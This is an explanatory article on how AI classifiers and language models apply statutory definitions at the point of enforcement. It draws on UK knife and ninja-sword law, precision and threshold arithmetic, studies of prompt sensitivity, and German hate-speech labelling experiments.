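# AI classifiers that apply legal definitions at the point of enforcement

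## Legal definitions, classifiers and the moment of enforcement

An AI classifier is a model that assigns items to categories. It may be an image recogniser, a text model or a prompted large language model, which is a system such as ChatGPT that has learned from vast amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Officials increasingly use classifiers to assess whether an object, a post, an image or a driver's conduct falls within a category written into law. A statutory definition is the wording that sets out what the category covers. The point of enforcement is when an official acts on the classification, for example by seizing goods, charging duty, issuing a fine or opening an investigation.

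Suppose an officer in London searches a man in the street and finds a small folding knife in his jacket. The blade is two and a half inches long and locks when open. The officer photographs the knife with a phone, which shows "bladed article, section 139". The officer can give the knife back, keep it, or arrest the man.

Much of the technology for this scene already exists. In May 2023, police forces across the UK tried out a website where officers upload a photograph of a knife. Software from the Metropolitan Police and the University of Surrey matches it to a knife in a database or, if there is no match, assigns it to one of eight types. According to *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle knife crime*, an article in a police science magazine, the police want to trace knives to the shops that sold them, and knowing the type of knife is enough for that. The imagined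 screen would show a legal category instead, and whether a knife belongs to it depends on how Parliament and the courts have defined that category.

### How a legal definition works

Section 139 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* makes it an offence in England and Wales to have certain articles in a public place. Lawyers divide such a provision into elements, the conditions that must all hold before the offence applies. Here the person must have the article with them, the place must be public, and the article must be of the right kind. That last element has a structure of its own:

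(has a blade OR is sharply pointed) AND NOT (is a folding pocketknife AND has a cutting edge of 3 inches or less)

The "or" widens the category to include articles that have a point but no blade, while the exception narrows it. Even when the elements of the offence are met, a person has a defence if they prove a good reason or lawful authority for having the knife. The Act lists use at work, religious reasons and national costume as examples. A chef carrying a kitchen knife home therefore has an article that meets the definition but may not be guilty of an offence.

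Other definitions depend on the intention of the person holding the object. An offensive weapon under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953 is an article made for causing injury, adapted for it, or intended for it by the person who has it. In *Knife and Other Weapons Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, gives a truncheon as an example of the first and a deliberately broken bottle as an example of the second. Intention doesn't change how an object looks, so a photograph cannot distinguish a screwdriver carried for a fight, which is an offensive weapon, from an identical one in a plumber's bag, which is not.

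An official normally applies a definition by stating the rule, classifying the facts under it, and drawing the conclusion. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law, takes this account from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who calls the process subsumption. The conclusion follows logically from the first two steps. Nearly all the difficulty lies in classifying the facts, because legal words have what lawyers call open texture, which means it can be unclear whether they apply to cases their drafters did not foresee. The usual classroom example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle.

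The officer's knife is such a case. The courts have held that a knife like it is not exempt, though it folds, fits a pocket and has a blade under 3 inches, and a careful reader of the Act might well call it exempt. A government information sheet, *Knives and offensive weapons information GDS FAQ*, lists the ruling in *Deegan* (1998) that a lock knife is not a folding pocketknife, because it is not immediately foldable at all times. It also records that a butter knife with neither edge nor point is a bladed article and that a screwdriver is not. Crimeline's note on *Sharma v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2018) reports that a defendant tried to reopen the point with a card knife. The judge accepted that its lock might be weaker than usual, but held that the meaning could not depend on the strength of a mechanism. Crimeline's note on *D* (2019) reports that a folding cut-throat razor was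 not exempt either, because nobody would aptly call a razor a pocketknife.

So the imagined screen is right, for a reason that appears nowhere in the text of section 139.

The officer still has to work out which offence to consider. Inspectors counted around sixteen knife-related offences in their *Inspection of the CPS's approach to knife crime* (2026). The CPS advises its prosecutors to determine the type of weapon and then whether the suspect carried it, sold it, threatened someone with it or used it. One object can also meet several definitions. A flick knife, whose blade springs open at the press of a button, comes under a 1959 Act that only magistrates apply and also under the 1953 Act, which carries a maximum of four years in prison.

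### How a classifier reaches an answer

One way to build a classifier is to train it on examples, each with a reference label, the answer that the builders treat as correct. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The finished model then scores new items. The knife software, now called Knife Hunter, was trained this way on more than 25,000 images of 550 types of knife, according to the University of Surrey's *Artificial intelligence system reshaping the UK's war against knife crime* (2025). This process does not use the text of any statute. If the labels were legal ones, the model would reproduce the labellers' interpretation of the law, including their mistakes.

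Test results also depend on what the examples cover. In the 2023 trial, forces submitted 570 images, and the software categorised knives that were already in the database correctly 99.2% of the time. *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle knife crime* has no figure for knives that were not in the database, which are the ones an officer would most want help with.

The alternative is to prompt a language model with the legal text, a description or photograph of the item, and a question. The model needs no labelled examples and can write out reasons. In 2023 a school district in Iowa, facing a law against library books that depict "sex acts", had ChatGPT screen its whole catalogue. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the case to illustrate a model picking one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. They distinguish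 ambiguity, where a word has separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear limits. "Folding" in section 139 was ambiguous until the courts chose between "able to fold" and "foldable at once by pressure", whereas "sharply pointed" is vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people resolve such doubts all the time, but they worry that a model does it at great scale, in confident prose that readers take as final, and usually without the traceable procedure that lets someone appeal.

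Researchers are still studying how well language models read statutes. *Judge AI* (2026) reviews several studies that found them promising, and mentions a 2024 study in which Engel and McAdams used the vehicles-in-the-park rule to test whether GPT could determine the ordinary meaning of a statutory term. Ordinary meaning alone is not enough for enforcement, since most people would call a small lock knife a folding pocketknife even where the law does not.

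The choice of legal text in the prompt also matters. The CPS's *Offensive Weapons Table of Offences, Defences and Applicability* exempts a folding pocketknife with an edge of less than 3 inches, whereas under the Act the offence begins only above 3 inches. A blade of exactly 3 inches is therefore exempt under the Act but not under the table. The table also lists the lack of a good reason among the points to prove, while the Act requires the accused to prove that there was one. A prosecutor would check the Act, but a model with only the table in its prompt may not.

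### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score that rises with the model's confidence that an item falls within the category. Somebody then sets a threshold, the score above which the output leads to action. In an invented example, officials X-ray 10,000 parcels, 100 of which contain a flick knife, and a classifier flags every image that scores above the threshold.

| | Flick knife | No flick knife | Total |
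|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 flagged parcels without a flick knife are false positives, because the classifier wrongly placed them within the definition. The 10 knives it missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly in the category, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are in the category, here 1%.

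Overall, the classifier is right about 95% of the time, while a machine that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more true cases. It might leave 60 true flags and 40 false ones, which raises precision to 60% and cuts recall to 60%.

The base rate does as much as the model to fix precision. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of innocent items that the classifier wrongly flags (here 5%), and *b* for the base rate. Then

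precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the same classifier, with the same *r* and *f*, is used in a police store where half the items are flick knives, its precision rises from 15% to about 95%. Its precision at the store therefore does not predict its precision at the parcel depot.

### What the model is allowed to do

A model can have four roles in such a process, and the same score can serve in any of them.

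In ranking, the model sorts the cases and officials work down from the top. The length of their shift then acts as a threshold, even though nobody chose it as one. All 10,000 parcels stay in the queue, but if the staff have time to open only 300, the other 9,700 go out unopened.

In filtering, officials see only what the model flags. An online platform that scans uploads for child abuse imagery and reports the matches does this for the police. In Iowa, librarians likewise did not have to read the books that ChatGPT passed. Officers decide what to do with the 585 flagged parcels, but the other 9,415 are delivered because of the score alone, including ten with knives that the model missed. Officials nevertheless often describe the arrangement as one in which a human decides. Officers discover each false positive when they open the box, but missed knives produce no record, so staff who see only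 flagged items cannot work out their system's recall.

When a model recommends, an official examines the item with the model's answer at hand. A customs model, for example, may propose a code in the Harmonized System (HS), the international nomenclature of traded goods. Countries share the first six digits of these codes and can add their own digits after them. The effect of a recommendation depends on the official. Deference is adopting the model's answer without an independent judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Over time, officials who rely on a tool can also lose the ability to do the task unaided, which is called deskilling and leaves them little choice but to defer.

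A classifier is deciding when its output triggers the consequence without human involvement. A traffic camera system that mailed fines without an official looking at the picture would be deciding. The remaining safeguard is contestability, the practical ability of the affected person to learn of the decision, see its grounds and have it reversed.

### From search to conviction

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the official does with it, and the law requires more certainty as the consequences grow. The steps below are those of England and Wales and draw on the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, the code of practice for searches under it (*PACE Code A 2023*), and the CPS's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*.

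| Step | Who decides | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Search or inspection | Constable | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the article is there |
| Seizure | Constable | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the article is a prohibited one |
| Fixed penalty | Constable or other official | Reason to believe that the person committed the offence |
| Arrest | Constable | Reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and to believe that arrest is necessary |
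| Charge | Prosecutor, or police in simpler cases | Conviction more likely than not, and a prosecution in the public interest |
| Conviction | Magistrates, judge or jury | Sure of guilt |

Under section 139, only a court can impose a fine, and only after conviction. A fixed penalty, such as one for a traffic offence, requires much less than a conviction and usually becomes final because the recipient pays it.

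Reasonable suspicion has no percentage threshold. Under Code A, the officer must genuinely suspect that the object is there and must have an objective basis for it in facts, information or intelligence; a hunch that the officer cannot explain never counts. An officer who could cite only an alert on a screen would have difficulty meeting this test. The CPS test for prosecution is closer to a numerical threshold, since it asks whether a reasonable court is more likely than not to convict. In limited cases where there are also substantial grounds to object to bail, the CPS can charge on reasonable suspicion under stricter conditions. In *Prosecution Code and Test 2026* (Charteris, 2026), the Lord Advocate set out a new Scottish test that uses the same "more likely than not" wording and also requires legally sufficient evidence.

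The question changes along with the standard, because a search depends on whether an object is present, while a charge depends on every element of the offence and any defence the suspect is likely to raise. If a well-calibrated classifier is 95% certain that a knife falls within section 139, and there is a 40% chance that the court will believe the owner carried it for work, the chance of conviction is at most 57% (0.95 × 0.6), assuming the two are independent. Courts also separate these questions. Ormerod and Laird (2021) explain in *Additional chapter offensive weapons* that, for an article made for causing injury, a judge may direct the jury that the weapon element is established but may never direct a conviction.

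A label can still pass from the initial stop to a charging decision without anyone testing it again. The CPS wants police files to identify clearly the type of weapon and, where appropriate, the size of the blade. If the officer copies "bladed article" from the phone into the file, the charging decision starts from a label that was good enough to justify keeping the knife for an hour.

### Things, identities and predictions

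Police also use AI to recognise faces and forecast crime, and people often discuss these tools together with the classifiers described here, but the tasks are different. Whether a face on camera belongs to a particular man is a question of fact that fingerprints or documents can settle, whatever the law is. Nothing available today can settle whether he will commit an offence next month. With the lock knife, everyone may agree on every physical fact, including the blade's length, and still disagree about how to classify it, because they are disputing what a legal phrase covers. Reference labels for that task have to come from someone with authority to interpret the phrase, ultimately a court.

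English search law draws a similar line. Under Code A, the power to search depends on how likely it is that the person has the item, and an officer may search someone who probably holds it innocently, such as a child below the age of criminal responsibility. Age, race, a known previous conviction or a stereotype about a group cannot support the suspicion unless the police have a description of a particular suspect. The line is hardest to maintain when a definition includes a mental element. To classify the screwdriver as an offensive weapon, a model would have to estimate what its owner meant to do with it. If it based that estimate on the owner's age or criminal record, it would be predicting a person's behaviour, even though its stated task was to classify a tool.

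## Choosing which parts of a definition a model can decide

In June 2025, the House of Lords debated a ban on "ninja swords", short straight swords with an angular tip. According to Westminster Brief's *Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) (Amendment, Surrender and Compensation)* (2025), a copy of the debate, Lord Lucas thought it impractical to train constables in such a complex definition and suggested an app that would identify a banned knife instantly. The minister agreed to examine the idea. A camera can supply evidence on only some parts of the definition, so anyone building the app would first have to identify those parts.

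### Sorting the elements

This work requires a copy of the law but no software. The first step is to write out every element, including exceptions and definitions in other paragraphs, and the "and", "or" and "not" that join them. The second is to ask, for each element, what evidence would settle a disagreement between two people who both know the law. The answers fall into five groups, illustrated here with examples from English weapons law.

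| What would settle the element | Example | What the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Something visible in the image or text | A zombie-style knife may have more than one hole in the blade | A clear photograph |
| A measurement | A prohibited curved sword has a blade of at least 50 centimetres | A ruler, or an object of known size in the picture |
| Context | A section 139 offence happens in a public place | A record of where the officer found the knife |
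| An exception | The owner of a curved sword has a defence if it dates from before 1954 | Whatever evidence the exception calls for |
| A state of mind | An ordinary object is an offensive weapon if its carrier intends to injure someone with it | Statements and conduct |

Exceptions have their own elements, which also need sorting. Some depend on a measurement and others on the owner's state of mind.

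An element can also be visible and still be disputed. A knife counts as a prohibited "zombie knife" only if it carries images or words suggesting that it is for violence. A photograph can show a skull on the handle, but two people may disagree about whether the skull suggests violence. A builder should mark such an element as both visible and open to argument, since a clearer photograph would not settle the disagreement.

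### The ban on ninja swords

The ban on ninja swords took effect in England and Wales on 1 August 2025, after a campaign by the family of Ronan Kanda, a 16-year-old killed with such a sword in 2022. Ministers added the ninja sword to a list of weapons that nobody may make, import, sell or possess without a defence. Possession carried up to six months in prison when the ban began, according to the Public Defender Service's *‘Ninja’ swords now banned*. The ban covers possession at home, so an officer applying it does not need to ask whether the place was public, as they would under section 139.

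The text in force from that date appears in Thomson Reuters' *Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) Order 1988/2019* (2025). A ninja sword is a sword with all of these features:

- a blade from 14 to 24 inches long, measured in a straight line from the top of the handle to the tip
- a primary straight cutting edge, which is the longest cutting edge that meets the handle
- a secondary straight cutting edge, which forms an angle with both the primary edge and the spine and has a length close to the blade's width
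- a blunt spine, meaning one not adapted to cutting
- a "tanto style" point, where the secondary edge meets the primary edge at more than 90 degrees and the spine at less than 90, or a reversed tanto point, where the two angles are the other way round

Antiques, which are weapons made more than 100 years before the alleged offence, fall outside the list altogether.

The Home Office's consultation paper, *Prohibiting ninja swords* (2024), proposed a looser definition that covered any "fixed bladed article" with a single straight cutting edge and a tip that was short relative to the blade. The department received 312 responses, and 64% of respondents supported the definition. Its reply, *Prohibiting ninja swords* (2025), named the two cutting edges separately, added the blunt spine and dropped the word "short". These changes made the definition easier to apply with a ruler and a protractor.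 But the reply also replaced "fixed bladed article" with "sword", which the Order does not define.

The Home Office acknowledged in 2024 that its draft would unintentionally ban a Japanese tuna knife with a 21-inch blade while leaving one with a 27.5-inch blade legal. Under the enacted text, the 21-inch knife may fall outside the ban, but only if it is not a sword.

Sorting the definition and its main exceptions gives this result:

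| Element | What would settle it | What one photograph can show |
|---|---|---|
| It is a sword | Its appearance, and a view of what "sword" means | The appearance only |
| Blade of 14 to 24 inches | Measurement | Little without a ruler in the frame |
| Two straight cutting edges | Looking, and testing for sharpness | Their shape, and perhaps a sharpened bevel |
| Length of secondary edge against width of blade | Measurement | A fair estimate if the camera faces the blade squarely |
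| Angles at the point | Measurement | The same |
| Blunt spine | Looking, and testing for sharpness | An obvious second edge, but perhaps not a fine one |
| Exception: over 100 years old | Context, such as records of its origin | Style and wear, which a modern copy can imitate |
| Exception: made by hand | Context, such as evidence from the maker | Little |
| Exception: of historical importance | Context | Little |
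| Exception: entirely blunt | Testing for sharpness | Little |
| Exception: only for re-enactment or sport | Context and the owner's purpose | Nothing |

Length is the hardest physical element to measure with a camera. A 24.5-inch blade is legal under this definition, but it looks about 24 inches long if it tilts 12 degrees away from the camera. A ruler laid alongside the blade corrects for this because it tilts by the same amount. A camera can measure angles and proportions without a ruler if it views the blade squarely.

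A camera cannot show whether most of the exceptions apply, and a language model that reads their text could misapply them. The religious defences for curved swords and zombie-style knives do not extend to ninja swords, so a prompt that treats the weapons alike would produce a defence that does not exist. The sporting defence does extend to ninja swords, but the Order still defines a sporting activity as a sport that requires a *curved* sword. Read literally, that excludes a martial art whose members use only straight swords, even though the minister had assured the Lords that the defences covered legitimate martial arts practice. An app that applied the definition as written would deny those members a defence that a court might well allow.

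The owner does not have to prove any of these defences. Once there is enough evidence to raise one, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A photograph could therefore support at most a provisional finding about shape, plus a list of measurements and questions for the officer.

### A mistake in a measurable rule

The rule on the secondary edge turned out to be wrong. From August 2025, the edge had to be within 5% of the blade's width, a figure already in the consultation draft. In July 2026, ministers asked Parliament to change the limit to "no more than 105% longer" than the width, and the House of Commons approved the change on 6 July (TheyWorkForYou, *Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) (Amendment) (England and Wales) Order 2026*, 2026).

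Some geometry shows what the error did. On a blade with parallel sides, the secondary edge runs diagonally from the primary edge to the spine. If *w* is the blade's width and *θ* the angle at which the secondary edge meets the spine, its length is

*s* = *w* / sin *θ*

Under the 5% rule, *s* could be at most 1.05*w*, so *θ* had to be at least 72 degrees. Only a sword with an almost square end qualified. A sword with a 45-degree point has a secondary edge 41% longer than the blade's width, so the ban did not cover it. Under the corrected rule, *s* can be up to 2.05*w*, so *θ* can be as small as about 29 degrees.

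The new phrase, "105% longer than", is easy to misread as "105% of", which would return the limit to 1.05*w* and leave the 45-degree sword legal. A builder who gives a model the corrected text should test the model on this sword.

Nobody seems to have done the calculation at the time. Westminster Brief's *Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) (Amendment) (England and Wales) Order 2026* (2026) covers the Lords debate on the correction, in which the minister said that police noticed the error only when they began collecting surrendered weapons, of which there were 3,942. The minister also said that everyone consulted, including the police, had supported the definition. The opposition told a Commons committee that it had warned in 2025 that the drafting was too narrow. The policing minister replied that no case had failed to reach court because of the error, according to Hansard's *Draft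 Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012* (2026), which covers several committees that sat that day.

In this episode, two kinds of classifier that would normally agree would have given different answers. One trained on photographs labelled "ninja sword" would have flagged the 45-degree sword, as everyone involved in the ban expected, and this would have hidden the drafting error. A program that measured the edge and compared it with the text would have cleared the sword, which was the right answer in law until the correction took effect, and so would have exposed the error on the first day of testing.

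In 2024 the Home Office used a 23-inch seax, an early medieval type of sword, as an example of what would stay legal, because the straight line at its tip was not roughly as long as the blade is wide. The correction changed the limit to about twice the width, so some of these swords may need another reason to stay legal, such as having no cutting edge along that line.

Any classifier for this ban needs the version of the text in force at the relevant place and date. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's draft *The Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) (Amendment, Surrender and Compensation) Order* (2026) repeats the 5% rule. Its definition of zombie-style knives also refers to a list of exempt sharp points that the draft does not contain.

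### Knowing the type of knife

Knife Hunter, which matches a photograph to a known knife or to one of eight broad types, is the closest existing tool to Lord Lucas's app. *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle knife crime* describes how the team built the database. They visited shops and police evidence stores and recorded each knife's blade length, materials, colour and retailer. They photographed the knives in different light, from different angles and beside other objects so that the software would work on pictures taken in the back of a police car.

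Police can use the results to ask retailers to stop selling a particular model of knife. The University of Surrey also lists logging weapons and tracing illegal imports as uses, and the BBC's *University develops AI tool to tackle knife crime* adds reports on crime patterns for police and policymakers. None of these accounts describes the system as indicating whether a knife is legal.

Adding that function would take more than a new on-screen label, because trade names correspond poorly to legal categories. The Home Office found sellers marketing several different types of sword as ninja swords. One, with a serrated 17.5-inch blade, was already illegal as a zombie-style knife before the ninja sword ban. Another, with a 25-inch blade, would fall outside the ninja sword definition despite its name. An object's legal status can also change. An owner could lawfully keep a plain 18-inch sword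 with a nearly square tip at home on 31 July 2025 but commit an offence by keeping it the next day.

A match to a known product could still settle much of the legal question indirectly. If the database includes a blade length measured in the shop, the officer does not have to estimate it from a photograph. A lawyer could record once which elements of the definition each product meets, and update the entries when the law changes. The match would also help with one of the exceptions, since a sword identical to thousands of factory-made ones is unlikely to be handmade. This approach fails when the owner has ground down or sharpened the blade, or when the knife is missing from the database. The fallback of eight types is much too coarse for a definition that depends on the angle of a tip.

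### Open texture

The lawyer going through the database would still have to decide whether a tuna knife is a sword. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who devised the example of vehicles in the park, gave the standard account of such problems in a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his account, a word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra of cases where competent speakers can disagree.

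Hart thought this unavoidable because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are therefore incomplete too. The lawmakers who wrote the park rule wanted quiet and gave no thought to a child's electric toy car. When one turns up, someone has to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. On Hart's view, the official who applies the rule to such a case is making a choice, because neither the facts about the toy nor the meaning of "vehicle" settles the question.

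The tuna knife requires the same kind of choice. If "sword" means a weapon, the knife is a kitchen tool and stays legal, but if "sword" describes a shape, a 21-inch blade with a handle may qualify. A model asked whether the knife is a ninja sword could give either answer with sensible reasons, and an officer who saw only those reasons would not know that the answer depended on a choice between two meanings.

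Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this silent choice of one meaning "ambiguity collapse". They describe several risks that would matter to an enforcement agency. A borderline case gets a definite label, so nobody can tell later that it was borderline. The model's criteria replace the official's, while the result looks neutral. If other systems reuse the output, one arbitrary reading can become the default. This could happen if police trained next year's classifier on this year's case files.

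Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument with examples and don't estimate how often such harm occurs. They also accept that a model must often pick one meaning to be useful. An agency that knows which legal question it faces can avoid much of the danger. Before the system goes into use, the builder can ask the model for the competing readings of "sword", have a lawyer choose between them, and record the choice where a defendant can find it.

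### Asking a model what words ordinarily mean

Some lawyers think using a model is a good way to make that choice. When a statute leaves a word undefined, courts commonly begin with its ordinary meaning, and a language model has learned from an enormous sample of ordinary writing. The American federal judge Kevin Newsom made this case in a dispute over whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked language models what the word meant, and argued that their training data could show how people generally use a word because it ranged from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. In a later case, on whether threatening someone with a gun leaves them "physically restrained", Newsom proposed a more modest role for models alongside dictionaries.

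The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel also argue that a model doesn't have to be perfect, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. This argument deserves some weight, because a judge relying on intuition and a favourite dictionary is not very precise, and surveys of the public cost money.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give stable answers and whether those answers resemble people's. It used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers a car and its accessories, an accident damages a satellite navigation system inside the car, and the question is whether it is an "accessory". An earlier survey had put the scenarios to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, who could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide".

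The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings, for a total of more than 18,000 questions. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and the other was GPT-4. In one wording, the researchers asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and in another they reversed the order to "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right. A respondent with a settled view of the word would give equivalent answers each time. The researchers measured a model's judgment by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply.

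Small changes in wording often led to very different conclusions. Agreement with the survey was moderate at best, and only for some models of particular sizes under some wordings. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party with an interest in the outcome could try phrasings until one gave the desired result. They also cite an earlier experiment by Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five questions from Hoffman and Arbel's work and also found considerable sensitivity to wording.

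The researchers also question whether a model can report how people use "landscaping", as Newsom's argument requires. They think it more likely that the model imitates what people have written *about* the word, in the dictionaries and online discussions in its training data. Its answer would then add little to the dictionary.

The study is a limited guide to current practice. Its models are well behind those available at the end of 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. It also compared the models with survey respondents, not judges, so it doesn't show whether a judge with a dictionary would have done any better, and Hoffman and Arbel's argument depends on that. However, the test is easy to repeat. An agency that plans to ask a model whether something is a "sword" can phrase the question in nine ways, and if the answers differ, it should not let the model decide that element.

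### When the model cannot settle an element

One option is to leave the element to the officer. The app reports what it can see and asks the officer to measure the blade, feel the spine and ask who made the sword. The German hate speech work in the next section uses a similar division into separate questions. But officers then need the expertise that the app was supposed to replace. In the 2025 debate, Baroness Doocey cited a review that found police lacked the training and resources to enforce knife law effectively. Officers will also judge differently, so until courts settle what the definition covers, the outcome for a sword's owner may depend on the officer. The trading standards body CTSI raised a similar concern about earlier proposals to ban certain machetes. It warned that enforcement would be inconsistent at first, because there was no fixed list of what the ban covered, and expected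 court rulings to resolve this over time.

The app can also return "undetermined", but only if the builder provides for that answer. The insurance survey gave people that option, but the models in the same study had to choose between yes and no. If the app's estimates of length from a photograph were accurate to within an inch, it could give an answer on length only for estimates below 13 inches, from 15 to 23, or above 25. According to the Home Office, the most common ninja swords have blades of roughly 17 to 24 inches, so the app would return "undetermined" for some of the swords that prompted the ban. The officer would then need a rule about whether to keep the sword. The law usually resolves doubt in favour of the accused, as a later section discusses, but that preference bears more directly on a conviction than on a brief seizure.

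If the agency keeps these results, lawyers can also use them to see where the definition is failing, for example when many undetermined swords have the same kind of tip. The agency would lose this information if the model had to answer yes or no.

The remaining option is to rewrite the law with measurable criteria, as the Home Office tried to do. Precise limits are easier for software and officers to apply, and owners can check whether what they own is legal. But sellers can also see what to change. Baroness Doocey reported that knife enthusiasts were already boasting online that blades over 24 inches would remain legal. The minister answered that crime with longer swords was extremely rare and that the limit protected legitimate owners. The Home Office included the uncommon reversed tanto point to stop manufacturers from flipping the tip to avoid the ban.

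Some rules may be worth leaving vague even where precision is possible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Shiffrin, who argues that a little uncertainty in traffic rules can make drivers pay more attention to the people around them. This argument is weaker for a ban on possession, because the owner of a sword needs to know in advance whether keeping it is a crime.

Precise rules are also harder to repair. A court can adjust its reading of a phrase such as "a short angled tip" when a case involves an unexpected kind of sword, but it has much less room to reinterpret a percentage. The 5% rule stayed in force for at least eleven months, and removing it required a new order and debates in both Houses of Parliament.

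## Breaking an offence into questions: German hate speech law

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred, depends on terms that cannot be measured, such as "hatred" and "public peace", and courts have spent decades interpreting them. Police, prosecutors and online platforms have to apply the law to enormous numbers of posts. Several research teams have therefore split the offence into smaller questions, which people or language models answer one at a time. This has worked very well in some tests, but in others it made no difference or made results worse.

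### The offence as a formula

Section 130(1) no. 1 carries a sentence of three months to five years in prison. The researcher von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, breaks it into three elements, two of which have alternatives:

(the post incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures)

AND it is suited to disturb the public peace

AND (it targets a national, racial, religious or ethnic group OR a section of the population OR an individual for belonging to one of these)

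The rest of section 130 contains separate offences with their own elements, such as attacks on human dignity (number 2 of the same subsection) and Holocaust denial (subsection 3).

Some of these terms are narrower than they sound. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) summarises how German case law defines inciting hatred. The conduct must be capable of creating or intensifying a strongly hostile attitude towards a group, and the speaker must intend that effect. Rejection or contempt is not enough. Courts also have to weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the dignity of the people under attack.

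Von Cossel works through a post that uses a slang insult for ethnic Germans, calls them less than human and says they deserve to be wiped out.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it incite hatred or call for violence? | Yes | It says that the group should be wiped out |
| Is the target protected? | Yes | Germans are a national group and also, at about 90% of residents by von Cossel's estimate, a section of the population |
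| Is it suited to disturb the public peace? | No | Germans are the majority, so the post does not realistically threaten them with exclusion |

The offence requires all three elements, so the single "no" means the post is not an offence under this provision, however vile it is. Von Cossel takes the last answer from a legal commentary and calls the case contested, and a lawyer who disagreed would know which answer to dispute.

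### Questions that laypeople can answer

The method began as a way to produce reference labels without paying lawyers to read every post. Zufall's team first tried it on 156 invented posts, because prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into any real post they found punishable. Prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre judged the posts using their own training, while one group of laypeople judged them using only the text of section 130. A second group of laypeople answered yes-or-no questions about the target and the conduct, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a verdict.

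The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. This correction matters when few posts are punishable. Two people who each picked 4% of posts at random would agree on 92% of them, simply because both would say "no" nearly every time. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* the rate expected by chance, then

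kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A later paper by Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (2025), gives the scores for these posts. The experts scored 0.79, the laypeople with the questions 0.48, and the laypeople with only the statute 0.31. The questions clearly helped, but laypeople who had them still scored well below the experts.

Zufall and colleagues then built the Legal Hate Speech Dataset of 1,000 German posts. Two paid laypeople labelled all of it, and a lawyer labelled about a tenth. The laypeople agreed moderately on whether a post attacked a relevant group (0.53) and on whether it contained any of the relevant conduct (0.56). They agreed less on the resulting verdict (0.33) and on whether a post incited hatred (0.11). The paper's abstract describes the labelling as consistent, which is fair for some of the questions but overstates the agreement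 on the verdict.

The dataset also shows that offensive speech is often legal. Of the 425 tweets in it that an earlier project had labelled as abuse or insult, fewer than 1% were punishable.

When Zufall and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels, splitting the task made little overall difference. A model that learned the verdict directly had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. Separate models for target and conduct, combined by the rule, had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.43, so they found more of the punishable posts but wrongly flagged more posts too. Only 14 posts in the dataset incited hatred, too few for a model to learn from.

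The labels leave out one element of the German offence, the requirement that the conduct disturb public order. The researchers followed a 2008 EU decision that sets the minimum every member state must punish. It lets states add the public order requirement, but the researchers omitted it because few states use it. Germany is one of those that do. Under their scheme, the post about wiping out Germans counts as punishable because it calls for violence against a nationality. A system that applied section 130 as von Cossel does would be scored as wrong on that post.

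### Putting the law in the prompt

Ludwig and colleagues tested whether language models could do the task if the prompt contained enough law. They used the dataset's 150 publicly available posts, which were invented and then labelled by three experts. The four models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, are now well out of date. With some prompts, the models had to decide only whether the constitution's guarantee of free speech covered the post. Other prompts named section 130, quoted it, or put it in simpler words. The most detailed prompts divided the offence into stages and added definitions and examples from case law.

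No combination of model and prompt had a kappa above 0.41 with the experts, which is lower than the kappa for laypeople who had the questions. Dividing the offence into stages did not help. With stages alone, two models scored about 0.2 and the other two scored zero. Adding the courts' definitions usually raised these scores, but the two highest scores came from prompts that only named a provision.

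The researchers then asked whether posts violated section 324 of the Criminal Code, which concerns water pollution, or section 1000, which does not exist. The right answer was always "no", but one model, Command R+, still flagged hateful posts. Its agreement with the experts' labels for incitement to hatred, measured by kappa, was 0.48 when the prompt named section 324, 0.41 when it named section 1000, and 0.32 when it named the correct section. The model was evidently responding to how hateful a post was and largely ignoring the law named in the prompt. Quoting a provision's text in the prompt mostly stopped this in Command R+ but not in Qwen 2.

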